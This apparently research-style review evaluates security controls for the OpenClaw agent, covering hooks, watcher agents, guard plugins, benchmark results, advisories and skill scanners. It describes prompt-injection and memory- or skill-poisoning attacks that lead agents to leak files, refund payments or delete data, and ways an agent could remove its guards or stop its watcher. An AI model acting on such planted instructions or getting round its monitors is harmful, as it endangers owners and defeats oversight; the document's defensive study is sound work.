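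A written rule works only if the model follows it. Nothing in the harness checks the model's output against the rule, so if the model overlooks it, misunderstands it or gives more weight to an instruction in an email, the tool call goes ahead. Anthropic likewise says in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that written instructions influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. *ClawKeeper* ranks its own skill as the least safe of its three levels and notes that an attacker could tell the agent to remove it.

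A plugin can enforce a rule in code instead. It can use the `before_tool_call` hook to block a call, change its parameters or ask the owner for approval, according to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*. ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw v2026.3.28* (2026) reports that version 2026.3.28 added the approval requests at the end of March. If nobody answers within two minutes, or within a different limit that the plugin sets, OpenClaw blocks the call. A hook can't permit something that another rule forbids.

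A hook that blocks every call that deletes files still works if an email persuades the model to delete them or the model forgets its instructions. But it blocks only what its author thought to describe. A hook that inspects only `exec` calls won't stop the agent from opening a tax return with the `read` tool. One that searches commands for `rm` must handle the same wrappers and chained commands as an allowlist, and will also block deletions the owner asked for. OpenClaw gives plugins hints about which files some calls will touch, but warns that they may be incomplete.

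Hooks are a natural way to control email, which network rules handle badly. A plugin can ask for approval and declare the number of recipients, the names of up to five of them, and whether they are outside the organisation. OpenClaw displays what the plugin supplies rather than deriving it from the message, so the prompt is only as accurate as the plugin. The standard message fields don't include attachments, so a plugin meant to stop an agent from sending out a tax return would need to mention the file in the prompt's free-text description.

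*ClawKeeper*'s own plugin mostly acts before or after a tool call. It looks for exposed gateways and weak file permissions, and can restrict the gateway to local connections. It keeps cryptographic fingerprints of three important files, including OpenClaw's configuration, and flags unauthorised changes. It logs the agent's activity and can scan the logs later for dangerous commands or leaked credentials. It also adds safety rules to the file of standing instructions that the model reads, but these have the same weakness as the skill.

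ClawKeeper's third level is a watcher, a second copy of OpenClaw that only supervises the first. Plugins in the working agent send the watcher a live record of the session, including its tool calls. If the watcher flags the session as becoming dangerous, it signals the working agent to stop and ask the owner. Unlike a simple hook, which checks one call at a time, the watcher can evaluate a whole sequence of actions. *ClawKeeper* argues that running the watcher separately also makes it much harder to disable, because an instruction to the working agent can't uninstall it.

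That argument is only partly convincing. The watcher monitors and pauses the working agent through plugins inside that agent, so if those plugins were removed, the watcher would keep running but could do neither. If both agents run on one computer under the same account, a working agent with an unrestricted shell could probably stop the watcher too. Sandboxing the working agent or running the watcher on a separate machine would help. The watcher also relies on a language model's judgement, so it can make the same kinds of mistake as the reviewer in `auto` mode.

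Running the watcher on another machine also has drawbacks. *ClawKeeper* warns that session data then has to leave the owner's computer. A file from the project's repository, reproduced in the SkillsMP directory, shows that a remote watcher can judge only what it receives, while a local one can also audit the installation, fix settings and reverse changes. *ClawKeeper* describes the local version as keeping all data on the device, but this is true only if the watcher's model runs there too, and most owners use a model hosted by an outside company.

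### Other guard tools

| Tool | What it inspects | What it can do | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawKeeper | Settings, important files, logs and live sessions | Fix settings, flag changed files, make the agent pause and ask | Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and two other Chinese institutes |
| SecureClaw | Settings, file permissions, network exposure and skills | Report problems, apply fixes, give the model safety rules | Adversa AI, a security company |
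| GuardClaw | Each tool call | Block the call before it runs | An individual GitHub account, tobyge |
| Interven | Each tool call | Block it, remove sensitive parts or wait for approval | Interven |

SecureClaw is the closest of these to ClawKeeper. Help Net Security's *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a plugin that audits and hardens OpenClaw, together with a skill. Adversa AI says the plugin runs more than 51 checks. A file from its repository, reproduced in Open Skill Index's *SecureClaw*, presents the audit as a tool for the model to use when the owner asks about security. The audit code is then fixed, but whether it runs at that moment depends on the model. Adversa AI's *SecureClaw* also advertises a plugin that "can't be talked out of protecting you". This reasonably explains the advantage of code over written rules, but it overstates the protection for an agent with Full Access, which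 can change its own installation.

*ClawKeeper* compares six plugins, including SecureClaw and its own, by five functions: threat detection, logging, behaviour scanning, protection of configuration files and hardening. The comparison does not cover whether each plugin can stop a tool call before it runs. An owner choosing a guard plugin would want to know this first, since a plugin that only detects and logs will record the deletion of a folder without preventing it.

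GuardClaw and Interven both use the `before_tool_call` hook. The GuardClaw plugin sends each call to GuardClaw's own evaluation program, which gives the call a risk score, and then allows or blocks it. GuardClaw's documentation contrasts this with monitoring, which detects events only after they happen. Interven sends the contents of each request to a scanning service, so the service receives any private data in the request, even if the owner installed Interven to keep that data from leaking.

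Interven also lets a call proceed by default if the scan takes too long, which its documentation describes as the user-friendly choice. OpenClaw, by contrast, blocks the call when one of its own plugin prompts times out. Interven's default keeps the agent from stalling when the service is slow, but during an outage the guard may block nothing even though it is installed and switched on. Owners can make timeouts block calls instead with the `failClosedOnTimeout` setting. Reinstalling or upgrading the plugin erases its configuration, so owners need to check their settings afterward.

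## Controlled tests: what the controls prevent and what they cost

Controlled tests measure how a control affects attack success and the agent's usefulness, while documentation and code show what the control should do. *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, published in October 2026, measured both effects for nine controls in coding agents. Tests on OpenClaw are smaller and mostly cover add-ons or modified versions.

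### Ten mechanisms in 40 harnesses

The survey covered ten mechanisms in 40 harnesses (27 open-source and 13 closed-source), or 400 combinations. Two people and three language models rated each combination from the documentation and, where available, the source code. They confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 combinations and absent in 83, but couldn't tell in the other 112. These unresolved cases included 69 of the 130 closed-source combinations but only 43 of the 270 open-source ones.

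Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 (53%) are opt-in, meaning that they do nothing until the user turns them on. This figure overstates how many safeguards are off by default, because one of the ten types of mechanism is auto-approve, which removes a safeguard and is safer left off, as it is in 26 of the 30 harnesses confirmed to have it. Without auto-approve, 83 of 175 mechanisms are opt-in, or 47%. Read-only mode is opt-in in 30 of 31 harnesses, and few people would want a coding agent that can't edit code by default. Excluding read-only mode as well lowers the share to 37%.

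Defaults also vary by type of control. Logging of the agent's actions is on by default in 20 of the 22 harnesses that have it, and restrictions on external tools are on by default in 22 of 29. The survey confirmed a filter for prompt injection in only four harnesses.

### The experiment

The researchers ran the experiment on six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. They prepared 23 tasks, each with a legitimate request from the user and misleading material elsewhere in the project that encouraged harmful extra steps. In one task, the user wants a scheduler that retries failed jobs, which the agent can build without taking any of the harmful steps. Nine checks test whether the agent did what the user asked, and five test for harm, such as uploading an access token or deleting backups.

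All six harnesses used the same model, GLM-5.2. Each combination of task, harness and setting ran ten times, each time in a fresh container, for 2,500 trials in total. The researchers left out logging because it records actions without preventing them.

| Control | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off → on | Utility, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
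| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Permissions for external tools | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |
| Limits on file locations | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
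| Distrust of the project's own settings | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |

Auto-approve is the only row in which "on" means less protection.

### Why the rows cannot be ranked

Attack success with the control off ranges from 8.3% to 98.1%, even though the model never changes, because each control has its own two to four tasks, with their own attacks. The agents rarely did the harmful things in the read-only tasks, even when nothing stopped them (10 of 120 checks), so read-only mode could not have lowered attack success by more than 8.3 points. The attacks in the allowlist tasks nearly always worked with the control off. Read-only mode prevented nine-tenths of the harm that otherwise occurred and the allowlist only about half, although the allowlist lowered attack success by 48.1 percentage points and read-only mode by 7.5.

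The rows also cover different sets of harnesses, because some harnesses lack a control or don't let users turn it off.

The percentages are shares of checks, not of tasks. One task required the agent to install a package from the internet. In a Claude Code trial with network isolation on, the agent passed all four checks of the local code but couldn't download the package. It got most of the available marks without finishing the task.

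The denylist's results look the best in the table, with almost no successful attacks and slightly higher utility, but they depend on a single task. In the other denylist task, no attack succeeded in any harness, with or without the denylist. About half of the utility gain came from reports that the attack would have spoiled by adding secret keys, so an owner shouldn't expect the same gain on work that nobody is attacking. A denylist also helps only if it covers the right commands: gptme has a built-in one that users can't turn off, and 24 of 30 attack checks on the same task still succeeded there.

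### Differences between harnesses

Some of the averages are not close to the result for any one harness. With limits on file locations, attack success fell from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, but it stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code and hardly changed in Qwen Code. The average across the four was 46.9%.

The allowlist reduced attack success to 18.3% in Qwen Code but only to 95.0% in gptme. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because a harmful program could still run through a programming language on the list. OpenClaw's documentation describes the same weakness. Distrusting a project's settings stopped Gemini CLI from starting, but the other four harnesses still completed all of the legitimate work.

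Turning on auto-approve increased attack success in all six harnesses, but it raised utility much in only three. In Qwen Code, GitHub Copilot and gptme, average utility rose from 59% to 95%. In the other three, it was already about 95% and barely changed. Gemini CLI, one of those three, gained 2.3 percentage points of utility, while its attack success rose from 3.3% to 100%.

With auto-approve off, a second language model reviewed the approval requests, so the experiment does not measure how well people review them. This model stopped few attacks in Codex CLI, where 81.7% still succeeded. One possible reason is that Codex CLI asked for approval less often, since the reviewing model can refuse only actions that the harness submits for approval.

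Controls can also make an agent more expensive to run. Claude Code processed 34 million input tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) with the allowlist on and 5 million with it off. Qwen Code used about six times as many with network isolation as without it. A blocked agent probably keeps looking for another way to finish the job. Costs would rise proportionally less than token use, because the totals include text that the model had already processed, which providers usually bill at a lower rate.

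### A hundred routine tasks

Network isolation would reduce the number of routine tasks an agent completes from about 91 to about 66 out of 100. This estimate treats shares of checks as if they were shares of tasks.

The benefit of network isolation depends on how many tasks contain an attack. Every task in the experiment did, but in ordinary use presumably far fewer do. If one task in 100 contains an attack, network isolation reduces the expected number of successful attacks per 100 tasks from 0.57 to 0.01, and the user gives up about 44 completed tasks for each attack prevented. If ten tasks in 100 contain an attack, the user gives up about 4.4 completed tasks for each attack prevented.

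If a control lowers utility by *U* and attack success by *A*, and a share *p* of tasks contains an attack, the agent completes *U* / (*p* × *A*) fewer tasks for each attack prevented. The control is worth having if a successful attack would do more harm than losing that many tasks. For network isolation, *U* is 0.245 and *A* is 0.563.

Auto-approve has the opposite effect. The user gets about 18 more completed tasks but, if one task in 100 contains an attack, also 0.66 more successful attacks. That is about 28 more tasks for each extra attack. A user might reasonably accept 44 failed software updates to protect a bank password, but 28 sorted inboxes would hardly make up for losing it.

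Users can do much better than these averages by changing the setting to suit the task. Of the 162 checks that the agents failed because of network isolation, 161 required a network connection. The agents did just as well on purely local work with the network off. Almost all of the utility lost in read-only mode came from checks that required the agent to change something. A user who turned on read-only mode for questions about existing files and turned it off for edits would lose very little utility, but would have to remember to switch.

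The calculation probably understates the disruption in one respect, because a single refusal can make a whole task fail. *Ajar* (2026) measured this effect more directly by running 97 harmless tasks, without attacks, with and without each of several defences. Two defences left agents with nearly the same amount of unnecessary access but differed by 37 points in the share of tasks they caused to fail. Developers therefore can't use the strictness of a defence to work out how many tasks it will make fail.

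### From coding agents to personal agents

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* excluded general-purpose agents, so its percentages are not estimates for OpenClaw. Some of its findings should still carry over, such as the weakness of an allowlist that permits a programming language. OpenClaw's default of running commands without an approval prompt is similar to auto-approve.

Network isolation is probably less practical for personal agents than for coding agents, which can do much of their work offline. A personal agent spends much of its time on email, chat and the web, so full isolation would block far more than 25 in 100 of its tasks. OpenClaw's own network setting is less restrictive because it applies only to commands in the sandbox.

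The approval results are the hardest to apply to real use because the reviewer in the experiment was a language model that always answered. That is closer to OpenClaw's `auto` mode than to prompting the owner, who may be asleep or may approve without reading.

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tested an approval layer on OpenClaw itself, using 47 attack scenarios and six models. With the layer, which looks for known patterns, the share of attacks that OpenClaw stopped rose by 2.1 to 17.0 percentage points, a much smaller effect than auto-approve had in the coding agents. The choice of model mattered more than the layer. With the layer on, OpenClaw stopped 91.5% of the attacks when it used Claude Opus 4.6 and 19.1% when it used DeepSeek V3.2.

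The other OpenClaw tests covered written instructions, add-on guards and modified versions of the program. None directly compared OpenClaw with its built-in sandbox on and off, or across its permission modes. This is a serious gap because every owner already has these controls.

### Written safety rules on a live OpenClaw

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and local files. They chose 12 harmful outcomes, including emailing the owner's passport scan to a stranger, refunding every recent customer payment and deleting the agent's workspace. They tested four models on 88 cases each and repeated every case five times.

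In 12 of the cases, the researchers simply made the request that could lead to harm. In the other 76, they first planted something misleading in the agent's memory, in the files that describe its owner and its rules, in its skills, or earlier in the same conversation. An attack succeeded only if the agent went ahead without asking for confirmation.

Without planted material, attack success ranged from 10.0% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 36.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Planted material raised the average across the four models to between 64% and 74%, depending on its location. Opus 4.6 remained the most resistant, but its rates rose to between 33% and 55%.

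The researchers then tried three defences with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had done worst against planted material. All three are text for the model to read. The first puts facts about risk in the agent's memory, such as that refunds are irreversible. The second adds rules to its standing instructions, such as confirming before it acts on outside services. The third is a skill called GuardianClaw, a checklist for the agent to go through before any consequential action.

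| Defence | Nothing planted | Planted in memory or conversation | Planted in owner and rule files | Planted in skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts about risk | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety rules | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| GuardianClaw, installed only | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% |
| GuardianClaw, loaded at the start of each session | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

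The two GuardianClaw rows are the most useful result for owners. The skill contains the same text in both, but if the owner only installs it, the agent doesn't open it when a sensitive request arrives. Installation counts therefore don't show how well owners are protected. Even when loaded, GuardianClaw did much less against malicious skills. A skill can include a script, and the agent usually runs scripts without reading them, so it can't check their contents against GuardianClaw's checklist.

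These results are better than one might expect from written rules, which nothing enforces. But any request for confirmation counts as a successful defence in this test, so an agent that asked about everything would score perfectly and be almost useless. The researchers did not measure how often GuardianClaw interrupts ordinary work, so its low attack rates can't be weighed against any loss of usefulness.

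They did measure the drawbacks of a fourth defence, which tells the agent to show its owner any lasting change to its memory or rules and wait for approval. This reduced the share of malicious changes that the agent saved from 87.0% to 5.0%, averaged over the four models. It also reduced the share of legitimate changes saved from 100% to 13.2% or less with every model. Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that the defence largely stops the agent from learning. This seems too pessimistic, because many of the "blocked" changes were probably waiting for an answer that the test didn't provide. A real owner could approve them with an extra message each time, but might also approve the malicious ones.

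The effect of a written rule also depends on the harness. *CoSec* (2026) tested the same instruction to protect a community's private information on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Over 208 scenarios, the violation rate fell from 82.7% to 58.7% on OpenClaw but stayed at 96.2% on Hermes. The agents completed slightly more of the harmless work with the instruction than without it.

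### Hardened versions and commercial variants

Some projects modify OpenClaw instead of adding to it. Niu and colleagues ran 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw with five models. The average attack success rate was 53.5% on OpenClaw, 51.7% on NemoClaw and 34.9% on SeClaw.

The test of NemoClaw largely measured credential leaks, which a sandbox around the whole agent does little to prevent. Many tasks checked whether planted credentials appeared in places such as the agent's replies, its logs or its calls to a simulated Google account. The credentials and the tools for sending them are both inside the sandbox. NemoClaw's apparently poor result is therefore weak evidence of how well it protects the rest of the owner's computer.

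SeClaw's advantage came mainly from resisting attacks through skills, which had an average success rate of 24.8%, compared with 68.0% on OpenClaw. Part of this advantage came from removing a feature. SeClaw doesn't load plugins bundled with skills, so attacks that used them never succeeded there, though they always did on the other two platforms. However, owners who need those plugins can't use them. Some of SeClaw's active defences achieved much less. Its checks on the agent's memory lowered attack success by about one point in the tasks they were meant to cover, and its filter for incoming text lowered it by six.

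*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 205 test cases to compare OpenClaw with five products that Chinese companies have built on it.

| Product | Company | Overall attack success |
|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | 16.0% |
| OpenClaw, with GPT-5.4 mini | None (open-source project) | 19.4% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | 29.6% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | 40.8% |
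| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | 49.5% |
| QClaw | Tencent | 54.9% |

These figures reflect both the product and the model it used. For example, QClaw used Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoClaw used GLM-4.6V. The researchers also ran OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5, the model in KimiClaw, which allows one fairer comparison. In that setup, 50 of the 205 attacks (24%) succeeded, compared with 40.8% for KimiClaw. KimiClaw's rate was higher even though its web interface blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms, a control the researchers don't describe for OpenClaw.

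The overall rates also exaggerate the danger to a typical owner. The "attacks" that succeeded most often were requests for information about the computer and its network, which an owner might make for good reasons. The study did not compare any product with a control on and off, or measure how useful the products were, so it can't show whether a safer product was better protected or just less capable.

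### Community plugins

Most tests of guard plugins come from people introducing a competing tool, and their own tool usually wins. *ClawKeeper* tested seven community tools on OpenClaw with the model GLM-5, using 140 attacks in seven categories. SecureClaw stopped 50% to 65% of the attacks in the three categories it covers, and ClawBands stopped 45% to 65% in the three it covers. ClawKeeper stopped 85% to 90% in each of the seven.

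The results do not include an unprotected OpenClaw, so some of these successes may be attacks that GLM-5 would have refused anyway. With only 20 attacks in each category, a single case changes a score by five points. The judges counted a defence as successful only if it left legitimate functions intact, but there was no separate test of ordinary tasks.

ClawKeeper did much worse when other researchers tested it. It uses a watcher, a second agent that supervises the first. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) adapted the watcher to attacks that plant false information in the agent's memory and take effect in a later session. They ran 120 trials for each defence, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack succeeded in 97 trials with no defence and in 82 with the watcher. It succeeded in 72 with ClawGuard, a research tool that checks actions as the agent takes them, and in none with the team's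 own defence, ZoneClaw.

The totals hide large differences between attacks. The watcher reduced secret copying of the owner's email from 21 of 30 trials to 8, but hardly affected a similar attack on chat messages. ClawGuard stopped the email copying completely, but the agent then finished only 20 of the 30 legitimate email tasks, compared with 29 without it. The researchers had to adapt both tools for the experiment and were promoting a rival, so the tools' own developers might have got better results. Still, 82 successful attacks in 120 trials indicates much weaker protection than *ClawKeeper* reported.

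Fixed rules helped even less in a test on Claude Code. *ClawSentry* (2026) compared its own monitor with claude-guardrails, an open-source set of hooks that block tool calls matching known patterns. Over the same 60 cases, attack success was 58.3% with no defence, 57.1% with claude-guardrails and 8.6% with ClawSentry. The hooks ran as intended, but most harmful actions took a form their patterns did not cover.

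## Audits, advisories and scanner checks: who verifies the tools' claims

Outsiders with no rival tool to promote have checked some controls. They have reported flaws in OpenClaw, audited its code, and compared skill scanners' verdicts with human judgement. These checks cover OpenClaw's built-in controls and ClawHub's scanners much better than add-ons, for which owners mostly have to rely on the makers' own claims.

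### How much each kind of check is worth

A demonstration by a tool's makers is the weakest check, because they choose the cases and can leave out failures. A paper by the makers is better because it describes the method, which lets readers criticise it, but the makers still choose the attacks and decide what counts as success.

Published flaw reports are stronger evidence, since an outsider often finds the flaw and the maker has to admit it. However, they cover only the flaws someone happened to find. In an outside audit, specialists search the code systematically, so they are more likely to find the serious flaws, although they can't say how many they missed.

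The strongest check is to compare a tool's verdicts with independent human judgement. People examine a set of cases without seeing the verdicts. Because the set includes cases the tool passed, the comparison gives an estimate of how much the tool misses. This works well for scanners, which sort skills into acceptable and suspect, but is harder to apply to a sandbox.

This order is a rough guide, and a small human comparison can leave more doubt than a thorough audit. Applied to five controls, it gives the following picture:

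| Control | What its maker claims | Strongest published check |
|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw | It covers every known OpenClaw incident | A test by the makers of a rival tool |
| ClawKeeper | It stops 85% to 90% of attacks in each category | A test of an adapted version by the makers of a rival tool |
| fs-safe | It keeps file operations inside a chosen folder | The maker's demonstration |
| OpenClaw's command rules and sandbox | They limit what an agent can run and reach | Advisories and an outside audit of OpenClaw |
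| ClawHub's skill scanners | They help users spot risky skills | Comparison with human judgement |

### SecureClaw, ClawKeeper and fs-safe

According to SecurityWeek, Adversa AI founder Alex Polyakov developed SecureClaw after giving up hope that repeated warnings would solve OpenClaw's security problems. Adversa AI advertises that the tool covers "every known OpenClaw incident" and all ten threats on a list for AI agents by OWASP, a security non-profit. The company supports this claim by matching each threat to a feature, but gives no test results.

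Adversa AI uses the word "covered" loosely. It applies the word to 21,639 OpenClaw installations that the company Censys found exposed to the internet in January, but SecureClaw can close an exposed gateway only if the owner installs it. Adversa AI also applies the word to a breach of Moltbook, a social network for agents, that exposed 1.5 million keys. A plugin on an owner's computer could hardly have prevented that breach. In Adversa AI's comparison, SecureClaw scores eight out of eight and its competitor ClawSec scores about three, which isn't surprising because the eight classes of threat come from Adversa AI's own research.

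Adversa AI makes a similar claim about every known CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, but names only one. Costa reports in *npm's AI Severity Number Doesn't Mean What It Looks Like* that OpenClaw had 429 advisories with a CVE in the first half of 2026. SecureClaw's audit checks which version of OpenClaw is installed, so it may be able to tell owners to upgrade. That is useful, but much less than a separate defence against each flaw.

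SecureClaw stopped at most 65% of attacks in any category of the *ClawKeeper* test. *ClawKeeper* also lists it as having no defence against prompt injection or malicious skills, although Adversa AI advertises features for both. The researchers may have tested an older version or misunderstood what the tool does. Adversa AI is more careful in its claims about prompt injection than in those about incidents. It says that SecureClaw makes prompt injection harder and that no product can fully prevent it.

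ClawKeeper has better evidence because its own paper reports an experiment. Two people reviewed the record of each of the 140 attacks and judged whether the defence had worked, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. Much of the remaining evidence is qualitative. In one example, OpenClaw prints a password from a file of meeting notes, but withholds it once ClawKeeper is installed. Such examples show that a feature can work but don't measure how often it does.

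The authors also tested whether ClawKeeper's watcher improves with experience. Its success rate rose from about 90% to 95% as it processed 100 new attacks. They say it also interrupts legitimate work less often with experience, but give no figures. An adapted version of the watcher did much worse in *ZoneClaw*'s test.

OpenClaw demonstrates fs-safe by showing a plugin writing a file inside its own folder and failing to write outside it. A demonstration on one or two cases is the weakest kind of evidence, but it is more convincing for a narrow claim like this one than for a claim to cover every known incident. OpenClaw is also open about the library's limits.

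### 550 advisories in six months

Costa, who writes for the security company Safety, counted 2,135 advisories that GitHub reviewed for npm packages in the first half of 2026. Of these, 710 concerned AI tools. OpenClaw accounted for 550 of those, or about a quarter of all the advisories.

GitHub's own database supports the count. For *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) downloaded every reviewed advisory on September 23 and found 629 for OpenClaw, more than for any other project. TensorFlow, a much older machine-learning library, came second with 421. OpenClaw's total is well above the "over 130" flaws that Niu and colleagues reported.

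Judging by the two counts, GitHub added about 80 OpenClaw advisories between the end of June and late September, or roughly seven a week, compared with an average of about 26 a week from the end of January to June. OpenClaw may have had fewer flaws left to find, or researchers may have lost interest.

A high number of advisories can reflect intense scrutiny. Costa found that OpenClaw's advisories arrived in bursts, including 102 on March 3, which suggests systematic searches, probably with automated tools. The security firm AISLE reported in February that its AI system had found 15 of the 73 flaws disclosed by then, more than any other source. OpenClaw describes every CVE against the project as "a career trophy". A little-used guard plugin may have no advisories because nobody has examined it.

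In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu studied 470 advisories filed between January 31 and April 15 and traced many of them to a few design decisions. OpenClaw handled trust separately in many parts of the program, so developers could fix a mistake in one part and leave it in another. For example, the connections to 15 chat services each had their own check on who could send messages.

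The count therefore reflects both scrutiny and real defects. Separating the two would require knowing how much effort people put into searching for defects in OpenClaw and comparable programs, and advisories don't include that information.

Severity ratings are also inconclusive. Costa's figures imply that about 39% of OpenClaw's advisories were rated high or critical, compared with 65% for the other AI packages. Costa explains the gap mainly by the fact that most people run OpenClaw for themselves, and a flaw that only a logged-in user can exploit is less serious when the owner is the only user. Costa acknowledges that projects also score flaws differently.

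### What counts as a flaw

OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30. It published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. The other 28 were presumably still open. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, it closed 95 as invalid. Some were plainly mistaken, such as those that treated an agent's ability to run commands as a vulnerability.

These decisions depend on what the project itself promises to protect. Those promises don't cover prompt injection unless it also bypasses another control, so an owner could suffer serious harm without anyone publishing an advisory. Advisory counts measure how often OpenClaw's code failed to do what the project promised, which is narrower than how often an agent can cause harm.

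In the well-known study *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and reported serious failures. OpenClaw objects that the researchers disabled guardrails, gave the agents broad shell access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get "out of the box". The objection about guardrails is fair, but broad shell access and no sandbox are the defaults, according to OpenClaw's own documentation.

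### Flaws in the controls themselves

The 470 advisories also show which parts of OpenClaw had flaws:

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Incoming chat messages, including checks on senders | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for shell commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handling of tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox containers | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
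| Other parts | 17 | 3.6% |

About a quarter of the advisories (116) concern command rules or sandbox containers, which are controls that a cautious owner would turn on. Many of the flaws in the chat connections were also in a control, the list of people allowed to contact the agent.

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the flaws in OpenClaw's command rules to one assumption, that a command's effects can be predicted from its text. Researchers found many exceptions, and each could become a separate advisory, so the 77 advisories are partly repeated evidence of a single weakness. Of the 39 sandbox advisories, 16 were rated high or critical. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the strength of the sandbox's isolation depended on how the container was configured, because OpenClaw itself did not enforce isolation.

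The controls still have some use. A command rule with a flaw that takes some skill to exploit can stop an agent from deleting a folder by mistake. Costa found that 541 of the 550 advisories name a fixed version, but an owner who turned on the sandbox in February and never updated OpenClaw would still have the flaws that later versions fixed.

### Rules for catching repeated flaws

After fixing a flaw, OpenClaw's developers try to stop the same mistake from returning by writing a rule for OpenGrep, a program that searches code for patterns. They tie each rule to an advisory, a report or a finding from code review. OpenClaw had 148 such rules when it published its post on security plans.

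The rules run automatically on proposed changes to the code. If a contributor reintroduces a file operation that an earlier advisory identified as unsafe, the rules should flag it before anyone accepts the change. Developers can also run them on the whole program to find similar mistakes. They use a second tool, CodeQL, to find more complicated mistakes that depend on how data moves through the program, but it is slower and takes more work to maintain.

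OpenClaw keeps its OpenGrep rules narrow because developers soon ignore a check that raises too many false alarms. But a narrow rule can miss a variation of the mistake it targets. OpenClaw gives no figures for how many repeated flaws the rules have caught.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of this approach. The researchers wrote rules from 229 OpenClaw advisories, then tested them on 217 others that they collected only after finishing the rules. Standard rules for Semgrep, another pattern-searching program, caught 21.7% of the flaws in the second set, and the new rules caught 66.8%. With CodeQL, the new rules raised the share from 13.8% to 75.1%.

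Most of the later flaws therefore resembled earlier ones closely enough for a rule to recognise them. This supports OpenClaw's decision to treat each advisory as evidence of a kind of mistake rather than an isolated case. It also suggests that a project using only standard rules could miss most flaws of this sort.

Zhang and colleagues designed their rules to catch as much as possible, and when they tried the rules on current code, people had to sort through many false alarms. OpenClaw's narrower rules probably catch less but are easier to run on every change.

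### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026, OpenClaw announced that the security firm Trail of Bits had finished auditing its code. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own post, reports 24 confirmed flaws. None was critical, 2 were high severity, 16 were medium and 6 were low. OpenClaw fixed all the "actionable" ones in version 2026.8.1 and in the long-term-support release 2026.7.33.

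The auditors used OpenAI's Codex to search for flaws, and Trail of Bits' experts reviewed the results. Several kinds of mistake recurred. OpenClaw sometimes failed to preserve the limits on an agent's permissions when a request involved several steps. It used more than one internal name for the same thing, so a rule that covered one name could miss another. It also sometimes checked one resource or action and then used a different one.

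OpenClaw has to check permissions again while a task is running, so that when an owner withdraws an agent's access, work already under way also stops. This matters particularly for personal agents, which may work on a task for hours.

The auditors found these flaws after outsiders had already reported hundreds. The outsiders had missed these, and the auditors probably missed others. The auditors found no critical flaws, which is mildly reassuring.

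The audit was not fully independent of the project's supporters. It was part of Patch the Planet, a programme OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits. OpenAI donates to the OpenClaw foundation, employs Steinberger and makes the tool the auditors used. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, each engagement begins in consultation with the maintainers. This gives a project some influence over what the auditors examine. However, Trail of Bits' engineers check the findings before passing them on, and the audit led OpenClaw to fix real flaws.

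The programme also works fast. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs and 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week. This work probably helps overworked maintainers more than a list of unchecked AI findings would, but its speed is a reason not to assume that every project got the slow, line-by-line review people may expect from an audit.

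### How ClawHub checks a skill

An audit of OpenClaw's code reveals little about the skills that strangers upload to ClawHub. ClawHub checks these skills with several scanners. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how the process worked at the end of May.

Suppose someone uploads a skill that sorts invoices and includes a short script. Static analysis searches the instructions and the script for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads saved passwords. VirusTotal scans the files with about 70 antivirus engines, which mainly look for known malware. SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA, evaluates what the agent would do if it followed the instructions. It might flag an instruction to control the browser, since sorting invoices doesn't obviously require that.

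ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, gives these results to a language model, along with information about the skill and its publisher. The model rates the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. According to OpenClaw, the rating mainly depends on whether the skill's name, description, contents and requested powers are consistent. A skill that needs a password is not automatically suspect, because many useful skills need one. If ClawHub marks a release as malicious and quarantines it, OpenClaw blocks its installation from ClawHub.

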